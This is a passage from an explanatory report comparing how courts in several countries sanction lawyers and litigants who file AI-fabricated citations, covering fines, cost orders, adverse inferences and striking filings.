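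Courts bear costs too, but they normally cannot recover them. *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) is an exception that gives some idea of the amount. A special master, a neutral paid by the parties, was handling a dispute over evidence when he found that a brief cited authorities that did not exist. He ordered two law firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 was for his own fees and $5,000 went to the other side.

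An opponent who expects to recover the cost of checking citations has more reason to check them, which raises the detection rate. A California appeals court made this link explicit in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. It found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a brief were fabricated and fined the lawyer $10,000. But according to WisBlawg (2025), a law library's blog, the court refused to award fees to the other side because that side's lawyers had not noticed the fakes until the court raised them. Federal judges who act on their own initiative under Rule 11 cannot award fees, even to an opponent who found the fakes.

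An award also deters lawyers only if they have to pay it. In November 2025, two of the people Paul had sued told the court that he had missed a 90-day deadline to pay $36,663 of the *ByoPlanet* fees, according to Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Knecht* (2025).

### Oregon's price list

In December 2025, the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025). His brief cited two invented cases and attributed an invented rule to a real case, so he owed $2,000. After looking at what other courts had ordered, Lagesen called these amounts reasonable for a lawyer who appeared to be doing this for the first time. The lawyer had apologised without clearly explaining what happened, which gave the court little reason to expect better in future. With any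 new brief, he had to certify that he had not drafted it with generative AI, had read every source and had verified that each one existed.

A fixed schedule of fines has some advantages over a fine that a judge sets from scratch. Lawyers know the amounts in advance, similar briefs bring similar fines, and a brief with more errors brings a larger fine. The schedule also sets higher fines for invented quotations and misrepresented authority, which partly makes up for those errors being caught less often, though Lagesen did not give that as a reason.

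The fines are still low compared with the cost of checking, so a fine alone could justify looking up a case but would rarely justify reading it. At the rates used earlier, a five-minute check of one citation costs $25 of a lawyer's time. A $500 fine justifies that check only if the chance that the citation is fake, multiplied by the chance that someone notices, is above 5%. At the 6.57% fabrication rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, someone would have to notice about three fakes in four. At a rate of 1%, the fine would not be enough even if someone noticed every fake. If a quick search that only confirms that a case exists takes one minute, or $5, the threshold falls to 1%, and at GPT-5.1's rate someone would need to notice only about 15% of the fakes.

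The court has treated its schedule of fines as a starting point. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (March 2026), the schedule called for a $16,500 fine for a brief with at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, but the court imposed $10,000. The lawyer had explained himself in detail, changed his office's procedures, and responded before the court announced the schedule in *Ringo*. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* adds that he had serious health problems. Two months later, in *Boersma v. Davenport*, Joyce (2026) ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $500 and dismissed her appeal.

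In *Williams*, Lagesen wrote that having AI write a brief and then "simply cite-checking" it bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law. The schedule of fines does not reflect that view, because a lawyer whose AI-written brief contains only real cases and accurate statements of law pays no fine.

### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky

Nine days after *Ringo*, a federal judge in Oregon applied the state court's rates in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family's dispute over a winery, and decided that they were not enough. The plaintiffs' three briefs on whether the case could be decided without a trial contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to *Parade of Horribles* (2026) on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar's blog. At $500 per fake case and $1,000 per fabricated quotation, the fine for Stephen Brigandi, the plaintiffs' main lawyer, came to $15,500.

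Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke then added the defendants' legal fees of $94,704.38, which brought the total to $110,204.38. This was the largest penalty of its kind in the United States as of October 2026. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, as quoted in *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), an account of the two orders by the legal-data company Vaquill AI. He reasoned that a lawyer who knows the fine for a fake case could decide that the time saved by leaving research to a chatbot is worth the fine. Clarke also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes him calling the case a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume".

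Rule 11 allowed a fee award here because the defendants had filed their own motion for sanctions. They had pointed out the first fake cases in April 2025. Brigandi later deleted the fake cases from the briefs but left the statements of law they were meant to support, and Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. The rule did not allow Clarke to fine the clients, although he found that one of them had probably used AI to draft the briefs.

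Clarke split the fees between two lawyers. Brigandi was based in California and could appear only alongside a local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, who had not signed the briefs. Murphy skimmed one of them three days after Brigandi filed it and didn't read the others. Clarke ordered him to pay 15% of the fees, or $14,205.66, under a local rule that requires local counsel to "meaningfully participate" in the case. Clarke added that this does not ordinarily mean checking the other lawyer's citations. Under the ruling, local lawyers still risk a penalty if they lend their name to a case without taking a meaningful part in it, even if they don't sign the briefs.

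Brigandi had not paid the $15,500 by June 2026, when Clarke ordered him to explain why he was not in contempt. The next month, Brigandi asked the court to drop the sanctions and said he had never used AI. The plaintiffs have appealed later rulings in the case.

### Sanctions on appeal

Rule 11 does not cover federal appeals. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (March 2026), the Sixth Circuit instead relied on Rule 38, which does, as Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* explains. Two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, had filed briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The court fined each of them $15,000 and made them jointly pay the other side's full legal fees on appeal and double costs, according to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). Each fine was twice the highest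 that Rodriguez had found under Rule 11. A month earlier, the Fifth Circuit had fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned lawyers without finding that they had used AI. The judges held that no filing should contain a citation that the lawyer has not personally read and verified, wherever it came from. Courts therefore don't have to prove what software a lawyer used, which is often difficult and which the lawyer can deny. It also means that lawyers are sanctioned for failing to check citations, not for using a particular tool. In a footnote, the judges explain that they counted only clear cases, leaving out typing mistakes and sloppy references, and that including arguable errors would have made the list much longer.

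Three weeks later the same court decided *United States v. Farris*, the criminal appeal in which an appointed lawyer lost his pay over a brief based on CoCounsel's output. All the cases in the brief existed, so searching for their names would not have revealed a problem. The judges also held that the lawyer fell short of his duties by leaving the supervision of AI work to "staff" instead of a lawyer. Refusing the fee works like a fine but has advantages as an incentive, because the court does not have to collect anything and the lawyer loses payment for the work he failed to check. A court can do this only where it controls the lawyer's pay.

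### Should Rule 11 change?

Jessica Gunder, a law professor, argued in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024) that Rule 11 could not deal with fabricated citations. In Rodriguez's summary, her reasons were that the rule does not apply to disputes over the exchange of evidence, that its procedure is cumbersome and that its safe harbor lets offenders avoid sanctions. She also expected judges to punish only lawyers who knowingly made false statements or were deliberately indifferent to obvious facts.

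Her prediction about judges has turned out mostly wrong. Rodriguez lists more than forty instances in which federal courts sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 for citing hallucinated material, and many judges have punished lawyers who did not intend to mislead anyone. The results in *Cohen* and *Iovino* are the kind she expected, but they are in the minority. Her points about procedure have been more accurate. Judges have largely avoided the safe harbor by acting on their own initiative, but this means they cannot award fees under Rule 11 and, in New York, must find bad faith. They have other powers for disputes over evidence, as the special master's order in *Lacey* shows.

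Rodriguez would amend Rule 11. Besides ending the bad-faith test and the safe harbor for fake law, he would spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves and let judges award legal fees without a motion from the opponent. The last change looks the most useful, because judges raise most of these cases themselves, and it would pay opponents for finding fakes in them.

The main objection to dropping the bad-faith test is the Second Circuit's worry about discouraging legitimate arguments. That objection is weak for non-existent cases, since lawyers have no legitimate reason to cite them, but stronger for misrepresented authority, because lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision stands for. An amendment limited to non-existent cases and invented quotations would avoid the problem, but it would not cover misrepresented authority, which is common and hard to catch.

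Ending the safe harbor would also weaken a strong incentive for lawyers to withdraw a filing as soon as the other side warns them, before a judge spends time on it. Rodriguez responds that fake law does immediate harm, and that opponents would report it to the court sooner without the 21-day wait. Opponents can already do that without asking for sanctions, by pointing out the fakes in their next brief, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*.

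An amendment would have to pass the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, a standing committee above it, and the Judicial Conference (the federal courts' policy-making body) before the Supreme Court could approve it. Individual courts can tell filers what they expect without waiting for an amendment. In its *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority*, the Oregon Court of Appeals asks anyone who uses generative AI to verify that every cited case exists and that every quotation appears in the cited case. Each paraphrase must also be "objectively reasonable in light of what the case actually says". This test for misrepresented authority is workable because it allows honest disagreement but still requires someone to read the case.

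## How do courts in other countries make lawyers pay?

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers whoever wins, so a judge needs a special power to make a lawyer cover the opponent's fees. In many other countries the loser pays at least part of the winner's legal costs. *Special costs in BC estate litigation* (Swabuk and Robinson-Dunning, 2022) describes the usual award in British Columbia as a partial repayment of the winner's fees plus proper out-of-pocket expenses. Australian lawyers call the same principle "costs follow the event", and judges can adjust it. In *Moli v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia ordered an applicant to pay only part of the costs because the case raised points of significant public interest.

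In countries where the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, a judge has to decide who pays what at the end of almost every hearing. If one side has filed fabricated citations, the judge can make its lawyer pay instead of the client or, if that side won, reduce the costs it recovers. An opponent who found the fabrications gets paid for that work without the 21-day wait that Rule 11 requires in American federal courts. Most of the known cases outside the United States come from three countries where the loser usually pays. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* gives Charlotin's counts in June 2026 as 173 for Canada, 74 for Australia and 59 for Britain, out of nearly 500 outside the US. His database depends on volunteers' reports, so the pattern may partly reflect who sends them in.

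Because costs orders are compensation, a lawyer may owe little even after acting recklessly. In December 2025 an Australian judge made a lawyer pay for a wasted hearing. QLS Proctor's *Out of depth principal ordered to pay hearing costs* (2026) reports that the judge said he was repaying the other side and sparing the client the bill, not punishing the lawyer. Australian judges take a different view in migration cases, where a statute gives them a separate power over lawyers. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Ranabhat v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship (No 2)* (2025), the judge stressed the need to deter both the lawyer and everyone else. The lawyer had to pay part of the appellants' costs, although the government had not asked for an order against the lawyer.

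### Wasted costs in England

English judges can order lawyers to pay costs personally under section 51(6) of the Senior Courts Act 1981. The court rules allow these "wasted costs orders" only if the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, the conduct caused a party unnecessary costs, and it is just in all the circumstances to make the lawyer pay. Either the opponent or the judge can start the process, and the lawyer must have a chance to respond. Because negligence is enough, an honest but careless lawyer can be liable, unlike a New York lawyer facing Rule 11 sanctions on the judge's own initiative.

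The best-known English example is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man with chronic kidney disease, was challenging the council's refusal to house him. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that did not exist, including one supposedly from the Court of Appeal. In February 2025 the council told his solicitors, Haringey Law Centre, that it could not find the cases. A month later the law centre called the problem "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain further.

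Forey told the judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, that she kept photocopies of cases in a box and had copied one of the five from her own list. He rejected this because the case did not exist, so she could not have photocopied it. He could not decide whether she had used AI, since she had not given sworn evidence, but he was sure that the lawyers had acted improperly and unreasonably either way. He was less sure about negligence, but thought it would apply if Forey had taken the text from an AI tool without checking it.

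The council claimed £5,147 for its application. Ritchie allowed £4,000 and ordered Forey and the law centre to pay half each. Earlier that day, he had ordered the council to pay Ayinde's side £13,500 because it had housed Ayinde only after a judge ordered it to and had ignored orders to file a defence. He now cut that award to £6,500 because he thought it wrong for the council to pay in full for a document containing fake cases.

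| | Forey | Haringey Law Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted costs paid to the council | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Cut from the fees the council had to pay | £2,000 | £5,000 |
| Total | £4,000 | £7,000 |

The cuts were larger than the wasted costs order, although they hurt the lawyers only if the lawyers did not pass the shortfall on to their client. They probably didn't, because he was homeless. The cuts also penalised the faulty work itself, since Ritchie reduced Forey's fee for the written work from £1,500 to £500. The wasted costs order covered only what the council spent from February 2025, after it had noticed the fakes. If the law centre had admitted the problem at once, there would have been few wasted costs to repay. Wasted costs orders therefore give lawyers a strong reason to admit the fakes but a weaker reason to check for them in the first place.

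Although the council had itself broken court orders, it ended up only £2,500 out of pocket instead of £13,500, not counting its own legal bill. It paid £6,500 and received £4,000. Ritchie also had his judgment sent to the regulators of both lawyers. Kingsley Napley (2025), the law centre's lawyers, reported that a more senior panel considered contempt proceedings in the case in June 2025.

English judges and tribunals have been gentler with self-represented litigants. *Citing the Unseen* (2026), a comparative survey, describes a British tribunal that refused to award costs against a claimant who relied on a false citation, because it thought the claimant had acted honestly and the public was still getting used to AI. That excuse has become harder to accept as the number of cases has grown. By September 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK (*76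 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026).

### Ordinary and special costs in Canada

In *Zhang v Chen*, the first Canadian case of its kind, Chong Ke, a lawyer in a British Columbia parenting dispute, had filed an application citing two cases that ChatGPT made up. Her opponent asked for special costs, which come close to the winner's actual legal fees, and Justice David Masuhara had to decide whether to award them. The province's appeal court holds that special costs have "a punitive or deterrent element", as BC Injury Law reports, so judges must be cautious about ordering a lawyer to pay them. They reserve special costs for reprehensible conduct or an abuse of process.

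Masuhara refused special costs. According to *Generative AI still no substitute for professional expertise, B.C. judge says* (Burns, 2024), he accepted that Ke was naive about ChatGPT and had not meant to deceive anyone. She had withdrawn the cases before the hearing, and both sides would have had to give the court copies of their authorities, which would have exposed the fakes. But he made her personally pay the ordinary costs of the application, because the fake cases and her delay in clearing up the confusion had made extra work for the other side. *Landmark Decision about Hallucinated Legal Authorities in BC Signals Caution* (McCarthy Tétrault, 2024) adds that she also had to review all her files that were before the court. Under this approach, a careless lawyer pays ordinary costs, and the court can order special costs for worse behaviour.

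The Federal Court of Canada has a two-step test. The judge asks whether the lawyer's conduct caused unnecessary costs, and then decides, with "extreme caution", whether the lawyer should pay. In *Hussein v Canada*, an immigration lawyer relied on references from an AI tool called Visto.ai and admitted it only after the court had issued four directions. The Federal Court (2025) ordered him to pay only C$100, although Associate Judge Catharine Moore had said in an earlier order, quoted in Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, that this delay amounted to an attempt to mislead the court.

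Moore gave several reasons for the low figure. The lawyer had apologised and had not charged his clients. The government's lawyers had ignored the court's directions and had not pointed out the fake cases, and she did not want them to benefit. She also thought the main problem was his failure to declare his use of AI, as the court requires, rather than the use itself. Her order says the judge in *Zhang* made no award, which is a small error, because the judge declined only to award special costs.

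The C$100 mattered mainly as publicity. Chief Justice Paul Crampton called it "a signal" to lawyers and said the court "won't hesitate" to order personal costs for undisclosed AI use (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). But the amounts don't closely match fault. Less than three weeks after *Hussein*, another judge of the same court ordered a self-represented litigant, Munchang Choi, to pay C$500, five times the lawyer's amount, over one invented decision (Schofield, 2025, *Federal Court judge strikes SRL’s submission in employment dispute*).

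The largest Canadian order here came from the Court of Appeal of Alberta in *Reddy v Saroya* (2026). A contractor had used a language model to draft a written argument for an appeal, and the lead lawyer filed it without checking the authorities. Seven of the cases it listed, nearly half, did not exist. When the opposing lawyer, whose own deadline was days away, asked about them, the lead lawyer suggested that typing errors were to blame. He later got permission to file a corrected version and used it to improve his arguments as well, so the other side had to respond again.

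Alberta's test is harder to meet than England's, because the judges must find at least a "marked departure" from reasonable conduct, or gross neglect. The lawyer argued that his error was inadvertent, and that a personal order would have a chilling effect on a profession learning a new technology. The judges disagreed. Court rules already required a link to each authority or a copy of it, and anyone preparing those links would have discovered the fakes. Alberta's courts had also warned lawyers about language models in a 2023 notice. His failure to follow it, together with his behaviour afterwards, made the departure serious enough. Such a notice makes it easier to penalise carelessness even where the legal test is demanding. British Columbia's courts had issued no such notice when Ke filed her application.

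The opponent in *Reddy* claimed C$68,266, but the judges awarded C$17,550 plus tax, which they calculated from a fixed scale for the steps that the lawyer's conduct had made necessary. The opponent had first said that the lawyer need not pay personally, and the judges themselves raised the possibility that the lawyer should. In *Ko v Li* (2025), a judge in Ontario imposed a different financial penalty by ordering the lawyer not to bill her client for the motion with the fake cases. He also ordered her to take extra training. The American appeals court in *Farris* similarly refused to pay the lawyer.

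Article 342 of Québec's Code of Civil Procedure works more like a fine, letting a judge penalise a serious breach in the conduct of a case. Canadian Lawyer's *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade* describes how a judge used it in October 2025 against Jean Laprade, who was resisting an award of about C$2.6 million in a dispute over an aircraft. Laprade had lost his lawyers and written his own argument with AI, and his opponents listed eight instances of non-existent or mismatched citations. The judge accepted that he had used AI to try to defend himself, but still ordered him to pay C$5,000 in addition to court costs.

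Lowrie (2025) quotes the judge as reasoning that Laprade had at best wasted everyone's time and at worst knowingly tried to mislead the court. The judge did not have to decide which was true to impose the penalty. The sum is fifty times what the lawyer in *Hussein* paid, which is hard to justify if professionals are supposed to meet a higher standard, because Laprade had much less reason than a lawyer to know what the tool could do.

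### Australia and Singapore

The Australian case *Murray v Victoria* involved invented documents rather than invented cases. Massar Briggs Law, a firm acting for Aboriginal people claiming native title (legal recognition of their traditional rights to land), filed a summary with footnotes to anthropological and historical reports. First Nations Legal & Research Services, another party to the case, had to produce those reports. After a long search of its own records and public databases, it concluded that most of them did not exist.

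According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Murray on behalf of the Wamba Wemba Native Title Claim Group* (2025), a junior solicitor wrote the footnotes away from the office, where the firm kept the real documents, by searching Google Scholar and taking the first result. Justice Bernard Murphy thought generative AI had probably produced the false references. Nobody at the firm had checked them, which its principal solicitor called an oversight.

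Murphy ordered the firm, rather than the junior solicitor, to pay the other parties' costs caused by the two defective documents. That puts the penalty on the business that can set up a system of checking. Parties normally bear their own costs in native title cases, as another Federal Court of Australia ruling confirms, so Murphy relied on an exception for costs that a party causes by acting unreasonably. He awarded costs on the indemnity basis, which covers more of the opponents' actual spending than the usual scale. He did so for carelessness alone, whereas a judge in British Columbia would have had to find reprehensible conduct to order special costs. He left the parties to agree on a sum or have the court assess it.

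The judge did not refer the matter to the regulator, because the firm had dealt with the problem as soon as it learned of it and both solicitors had apologised. He thought publishing his reasons was enough censure. He had originally given them only in court, but published them after colleagues told him that false AI citations were a growing problem. He named the principal but not the junior solicitor.

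In *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2025), also in Australia, the judge ordered an individual lawyer to pay the government's costs of A$8,371.30 and made a referral. The lawyer had researched with one AI system, Claude, and asked another, Microsoft's Copilot, to confirm the results, but the submissions still cited cases that did not exist. Checking results with a second AI system verifies them only if someone also looks at the original source.

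Singapore uses the same three-part test as England. In *Tajudin v Suriaya* (2025), an assistant registrar of the High Court made a lawyer pay the opponent S$800 for citing one invented case. *Citing the Unseen* reports that a family court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay about S$1,000 and to declare any use of AI in future filings. Singapore courts can also make lawyers pay costs personally for problems unrelated to AI. In an accident claim, the Singapore Magistrate's Court (2026) withheld interest for several periods and told a lawyer to show why she should not pay costs herself.

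### Abusive litigation in Italy, and cases from Chile and Israel

Italian judges have relied on Article 96 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which penalises a party who litigates in bad faith or with gross negligence. In March 2025 the Florence court refused to apply it to a party whose lawyers had cited Supreme Court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judges reasoned that the fake decisions only added support to a defence the party had already raised. In September 2025 the Turin court applied Article 96 to a claimant whose AI-assisted filing was a disorderly collection of abstract and mostly irrelevant citations. She had to pay €500 to each opponent and €500 to a state fund.

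The fake cases in Florence led to no penalty under Article 96, but the irrelevant citations in Turin did. This difference makes sense if Article 96 is meant to punish pointless lawsuits, but it does little to make lawyers check their sources. Article 96 also penalises the losing party, who may know nothing about how the lawyer did the research. The client could try to recover the money from the lawyer, but few would do so for €500.

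Chilean and Israeli judges have penalised lawyers more directly. Charlotin records two rulings from January 2026. A court in Concepción, Chile, imposed a monetary sanction on a lawyer who had cited a fabricated case. A court in Nazareth, Israel, refused to award any legal costs to the winning side because its lawyer had done the same. This is harsher than Ritchie's cuts in *Ayinde*, and it gives even a lawyer with a strong case a reason to check citations. But the client bears the loss unless the lawyer reimburses them. *Citing the Unseen* reports that another Israeli court fined lawyers 3,000 and 7,500 shekels in separate cases and rejected one lawyer's attempt to blame the software and an intern.

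### What judges must find, and what lawyers pay

| Case | What the judge must find | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* (England) | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that wasted costs | Barrister and law centre | £2,000 each, and £7,000 off recoverable costs |
| *Zhang* (British Columbia) | Conduct that caused extra costs; reprehensible conduct for special costs | Lawyer | Ordinary costs of the application |
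| *Hussein* (Canada, Federal Court) | Unnecessary costs, then a cautious use of discretion | Lawyer | C$100 |
| *Reddy* (Alberta) | A marked departure from reasonable conduct, or gross neglect | Lead lawyer | C$17,550 plus tax |
| *Laprade* (Québec) | A serious procedural breach | Self-represented litigant | C$5,000 |
| *Murray* (Australia) | Unreasonable conduct that caused costs | Law firm | Opponents' costs, with no sum fixed |
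| *Tajudin* (Singapore) | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that wasted costs | Lawyer | S$800 |
| Turin (Italy) | Bad faith or gross negligence | Client | €500 to each opponent and €500 to the state |

None of these judges had to find that a lawyer lied. Some of the legal tests are stricter than others, but a test's strictness is a poor guide to the size of the award. Alberta has one of the most demanding tests, yet its court made the largest award, mainly because the lawyer's handling of the problem created so much extra work. The amount also depends on the scale that the court uses. As with American fee awards, a lawyer cannot know the sum in advance, but it is likely to be far below the $94,704 in *Couvrette*.

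Most of these amounts are too small by themselves to justify checking. In the earlier example of a 20-citation brief, the loss had to exceed about $9,150 to justify checking at a 30% detection rate, or $3,050 at 90%. Of the fixed amounts, only the one in *Reddy* is clearly above $9,150, though the law centre's £7,000 in *Ayinde* is close. The A$8,371.30 in *JNE24* is above $3,050, but the sums in *Hussein* and *Tajudin* are below it.

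Cost orders may encourage care more by raising the chance of detection than by increasing the lawyer's loss, but the prospect of recovering costs does not always lead opponents to report fake cases. In *Hussein*, the government's lawyers did not report them even though the court could have ordered costs in their favour. Moore kept the award small because of their silence, which gives opponents a further reason to speak up but also reduced the penalty for the lawyer who had not checked the cases.

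## When does careless AI use count against the case itself?

Fines and cost orders penalize whoever failed to check the AI output, but usually don't affect the lawsuit itself. A judge can also let the mistake hurt the case by ignoring an argument, striking a brief (removing it from consideration) or ending the lawsuit. Law firms often warn clients about the adverse inference, a conclusion a court draws against a party from what the party hid, lost or failed to explain. Courts have almost never drawn one over unchecked AI output. The inference deals with missing evidence, whereas a fake citation is visible in the filing.

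### Adverse inference and lost evidence

Courts draw this inference because people rarely destroy documents that help them. In a ruling published by the Delaware Courts, a judge found that a defendant had intentionally destroyed evidence, and inferred that the plaintiffs' agent had no authority to enter into the disputed loans and that the defendant knew it. The plaintiffs won on that basis. A party gains nothing by destroying a document instead of producing it if the court assumes the worst about what it contained.

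In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence. Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026), an article from the law firm McGuireWoods, explains that the rule applies when a party should have kept information for a lawsuit it expected or was already fighting, the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nothing can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". An adverse inference, a dismissal or a default judgment (a loss without a trial) requires a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, so even gross carelessness is not enough.

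Judges can infer that intent from conduct. The former basketball player Charles Oakley took no steps to preserve his text messages while suing the owners of Madison Square Garden. The judge called this "so stunningly derelict as to evince intentionality" and allowed an adverse inference but refused to dismiss the case, according to eDiscovery Today's *Stunningly Derelict Attempt to Preserve Test Messages Leads to Sanctions* (2025).

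Delaware's business court can impose sanctions for recklessness. In a lawsuit over the sale of World Wrestling Entertainment, Vince McMahon and others had set their Signal messages to delete automatically even though company lawyers had told them to preserve evidence. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) explains that the judge presumed certain facts against them and required clear and convincing evidence to rebut those facts.

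### Missing prompts and logs

Rule 37(e) has no exception for AI records. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's survey of the rulings, finds that courts treat prompts and outputs like any other electronic evidence. But the rule works poorly when a lawyer has filed fabricated citations, because a court can look up a citation without seeing the chat that produced it. Prompts that a lawyer writes for a case may also be protected work product, which the other side normally cannot demand. In 2025 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to hand over a full ChatGPT transcript, but only because the lawyer had already disclosed part of it.

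The lost records must also be relevant. During its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* lost some logs from an internal AI tool because an employee thought the system kept them for a year instead of 90 days. The judge held that the logs were irrelevant, so Rule 37(e) did not apply to their accidental loss. Many AI services delete records within 30 days by default, so someone can lose them by forgetting to change a setting, without intending to hide anything.

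The one clear example of an adverse inference over fabricated quotations is *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The plaintiff's lawyer, Gregory Harp, had filed a brief with four invented quotations from real cases. He told Judge Harold Mooty that no AI had written "a single word" of it and offered to look for his ChatGPT history. Mooty ordered him to produce the history. Three days later, Harp cancelled his account and requested a $5.27 refund, which ended his access before the deadline. He then told the court in an unsigned note that his account "has been deleted". Mooty inferred that the history would have shown that ChatGPT produced the quotations.

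The inference made little practical difference, because Mooty could have sanctioned Harp for the quotations whether or not AI had written them, and he held that Harp's misconduct had no bearing on the merits of the client's case. He also doubted that Rule 37(e) applied, because Harp had deprived the court, not the other party, of the evidence. Mooty thought a public reprimand was enough for the quotations alone, but for the cover-up he added removal from the case, a six-month suspension from practising in that court and a referral. The added penalties give lawyers a strong reason to keep the chat log after an error comes to light, but little extra reason to check the brief beforehand.

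Deleted logs matter more when the use of AI is part of the dispute. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* (2026), a Delaware judge found that a video game company had followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations in a plan to push out the heads of a studio it had bought (eDiscovery Today, *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company*, 2026). The chief executive had deleted some of the chats. Stuhlmiller and Guarnera say the judge scrutinised the deletion, but they don't mention her drawing an inference from it.

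Expert witnesses are more exposed than lawyers, because the other side is entitled to know the basis of an expert's opinion. In a pollution lawsuit in Connecticut, historian Naomi Oreskes's team used GPT-4o to choose which documents she would review. A magistrate judge ordered the environmental group that hired her to disclose the prompts, and the group objected that the prompts did not exist, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the order in November and set a deadline of 18 December.

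The judge has not yet decided what happens if the group cannot comply. Separately, under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that fails to disclose the required basis of an expert's opinion generally cannot use that evidence unless the failure was justified or harmless. The court does not need to find intent, so an expert's testimony could be excluded just because she kept poor records.

Prompts that are kept can be embarrassing too. In *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, Koebler (2026) describes the ChatGPT prompts behind an expert report that defended 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. An expert with prompts like the one in the headline would be tempted to delete them, so the penalty for deletion has to be large enough to outweigh that temptation.

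### What courts do more often

Charlotin lists 50 rulings dated 9 to 23 January 2026. In 21 of them the outcome was a warning. Only five entries show a judge acting against the case itself. One judge ignored an AI-written legal analysis, two struck filings, one dismissed a claim, and one recommended dismissal. No entry mentions an adverse inference. Five is probably an undercount, because when a judge disregards a fake case and warns the litigant, the list may record only the warning.

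| Response | What the party loses | What the judge usually has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard the citation | One authority | The source does not exist or does not support the point |
| Treat the point as waived | The argument | The party offered no real support for it |
| Strike the filing | The document, sometimes with a chance to replace it | The filing broke the court's rules |
| Exclude the expert | A witness's evidence | The evidence is unreliable |
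| Adverse inference under Rule 37(e) | A disputed fact | Intent to deprive the other side of evidence |
| Dismissal or default | The case | Serious or repeated misconduct |

A court's mildest response is to disregard the citation. Charlotin notes that an Alberta judge did this in *NCR v KKB* (2025) and ordered no costs against the self-represented litigant responsible. In *Geismayr v. The Owners, Strata Plan KAS 1970* (2025), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and disputes between apartment owners, gave no weight to cases that Microsoft's Copilot had invented. This response is fair, but it barely deters anyone, because a litigant who has no real authority for a point is no worse off for citing a fake one.

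Waiver is a more serious consequence. Courts expect parties to support their arguments and may treat an unsupported argument as waived. A party that cites a fabricated case can then lose a point it would have won by citing a real one, which is a good reason to look for the real case.

Striking a filing removes its sound arguments along with the bad ones. In *In re Turner* (2025), an Iowa disciplinary matter, the court struck a lawyer's motion that contained one fabricated case. Teaching material from Midwest Frontier AI quotes Iowa rulings that hold lawyers and self-represented litigants to the same duty to verify AI output. In *Mavy v. Commissioner*, the Arizona case mentioned earlier, the judge struck the brief and withdrew the lawyer's permission to appear. A later order reversed all the sanctions, then reinstated those two on other grounds.

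The best-known exclusion of an expert over AI errors came in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes. The state's expert was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. His declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o to help draft it, and thought the model had taken his "[cite]" placeholders as requests for references. The judge accepted that this was an honest mistake but held that it "shatters his credibility", excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She suggested a lawyer's reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the result.

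Excluding Hancock as an expert penalized the state's lawyers, who had not known about the fake references. But the state still defeated the request to block the law the same day, on grounds that did not depend on him. According to AFP, Charlotin said that the credibility of a lawyer caught with hallucinations is "in tatters", but that some still win because they were right on the merits. In one case AFP describes, the judge fined the lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of the motion. Lost trust is hard to measure, since a judge who reads the rest of a brief more sceptically need not say so.

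### Arbitration

Arbitrators decide disputes in private, with powers that come mainly from the parties' agreement. They normally cannot suspend a lawyer or punish one for contempt, so inferences and costs are their main tools. The *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025), published by the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body, covers both. Under article 4.7, if a party breaks a direction on AI, arbitrators should assess the effect on the proceedings. They may then remedy the breach, draw conclusions from it, "including drawing adverse inferences, if appropriate", and take it into account when awarding costs. The article does not require intent.

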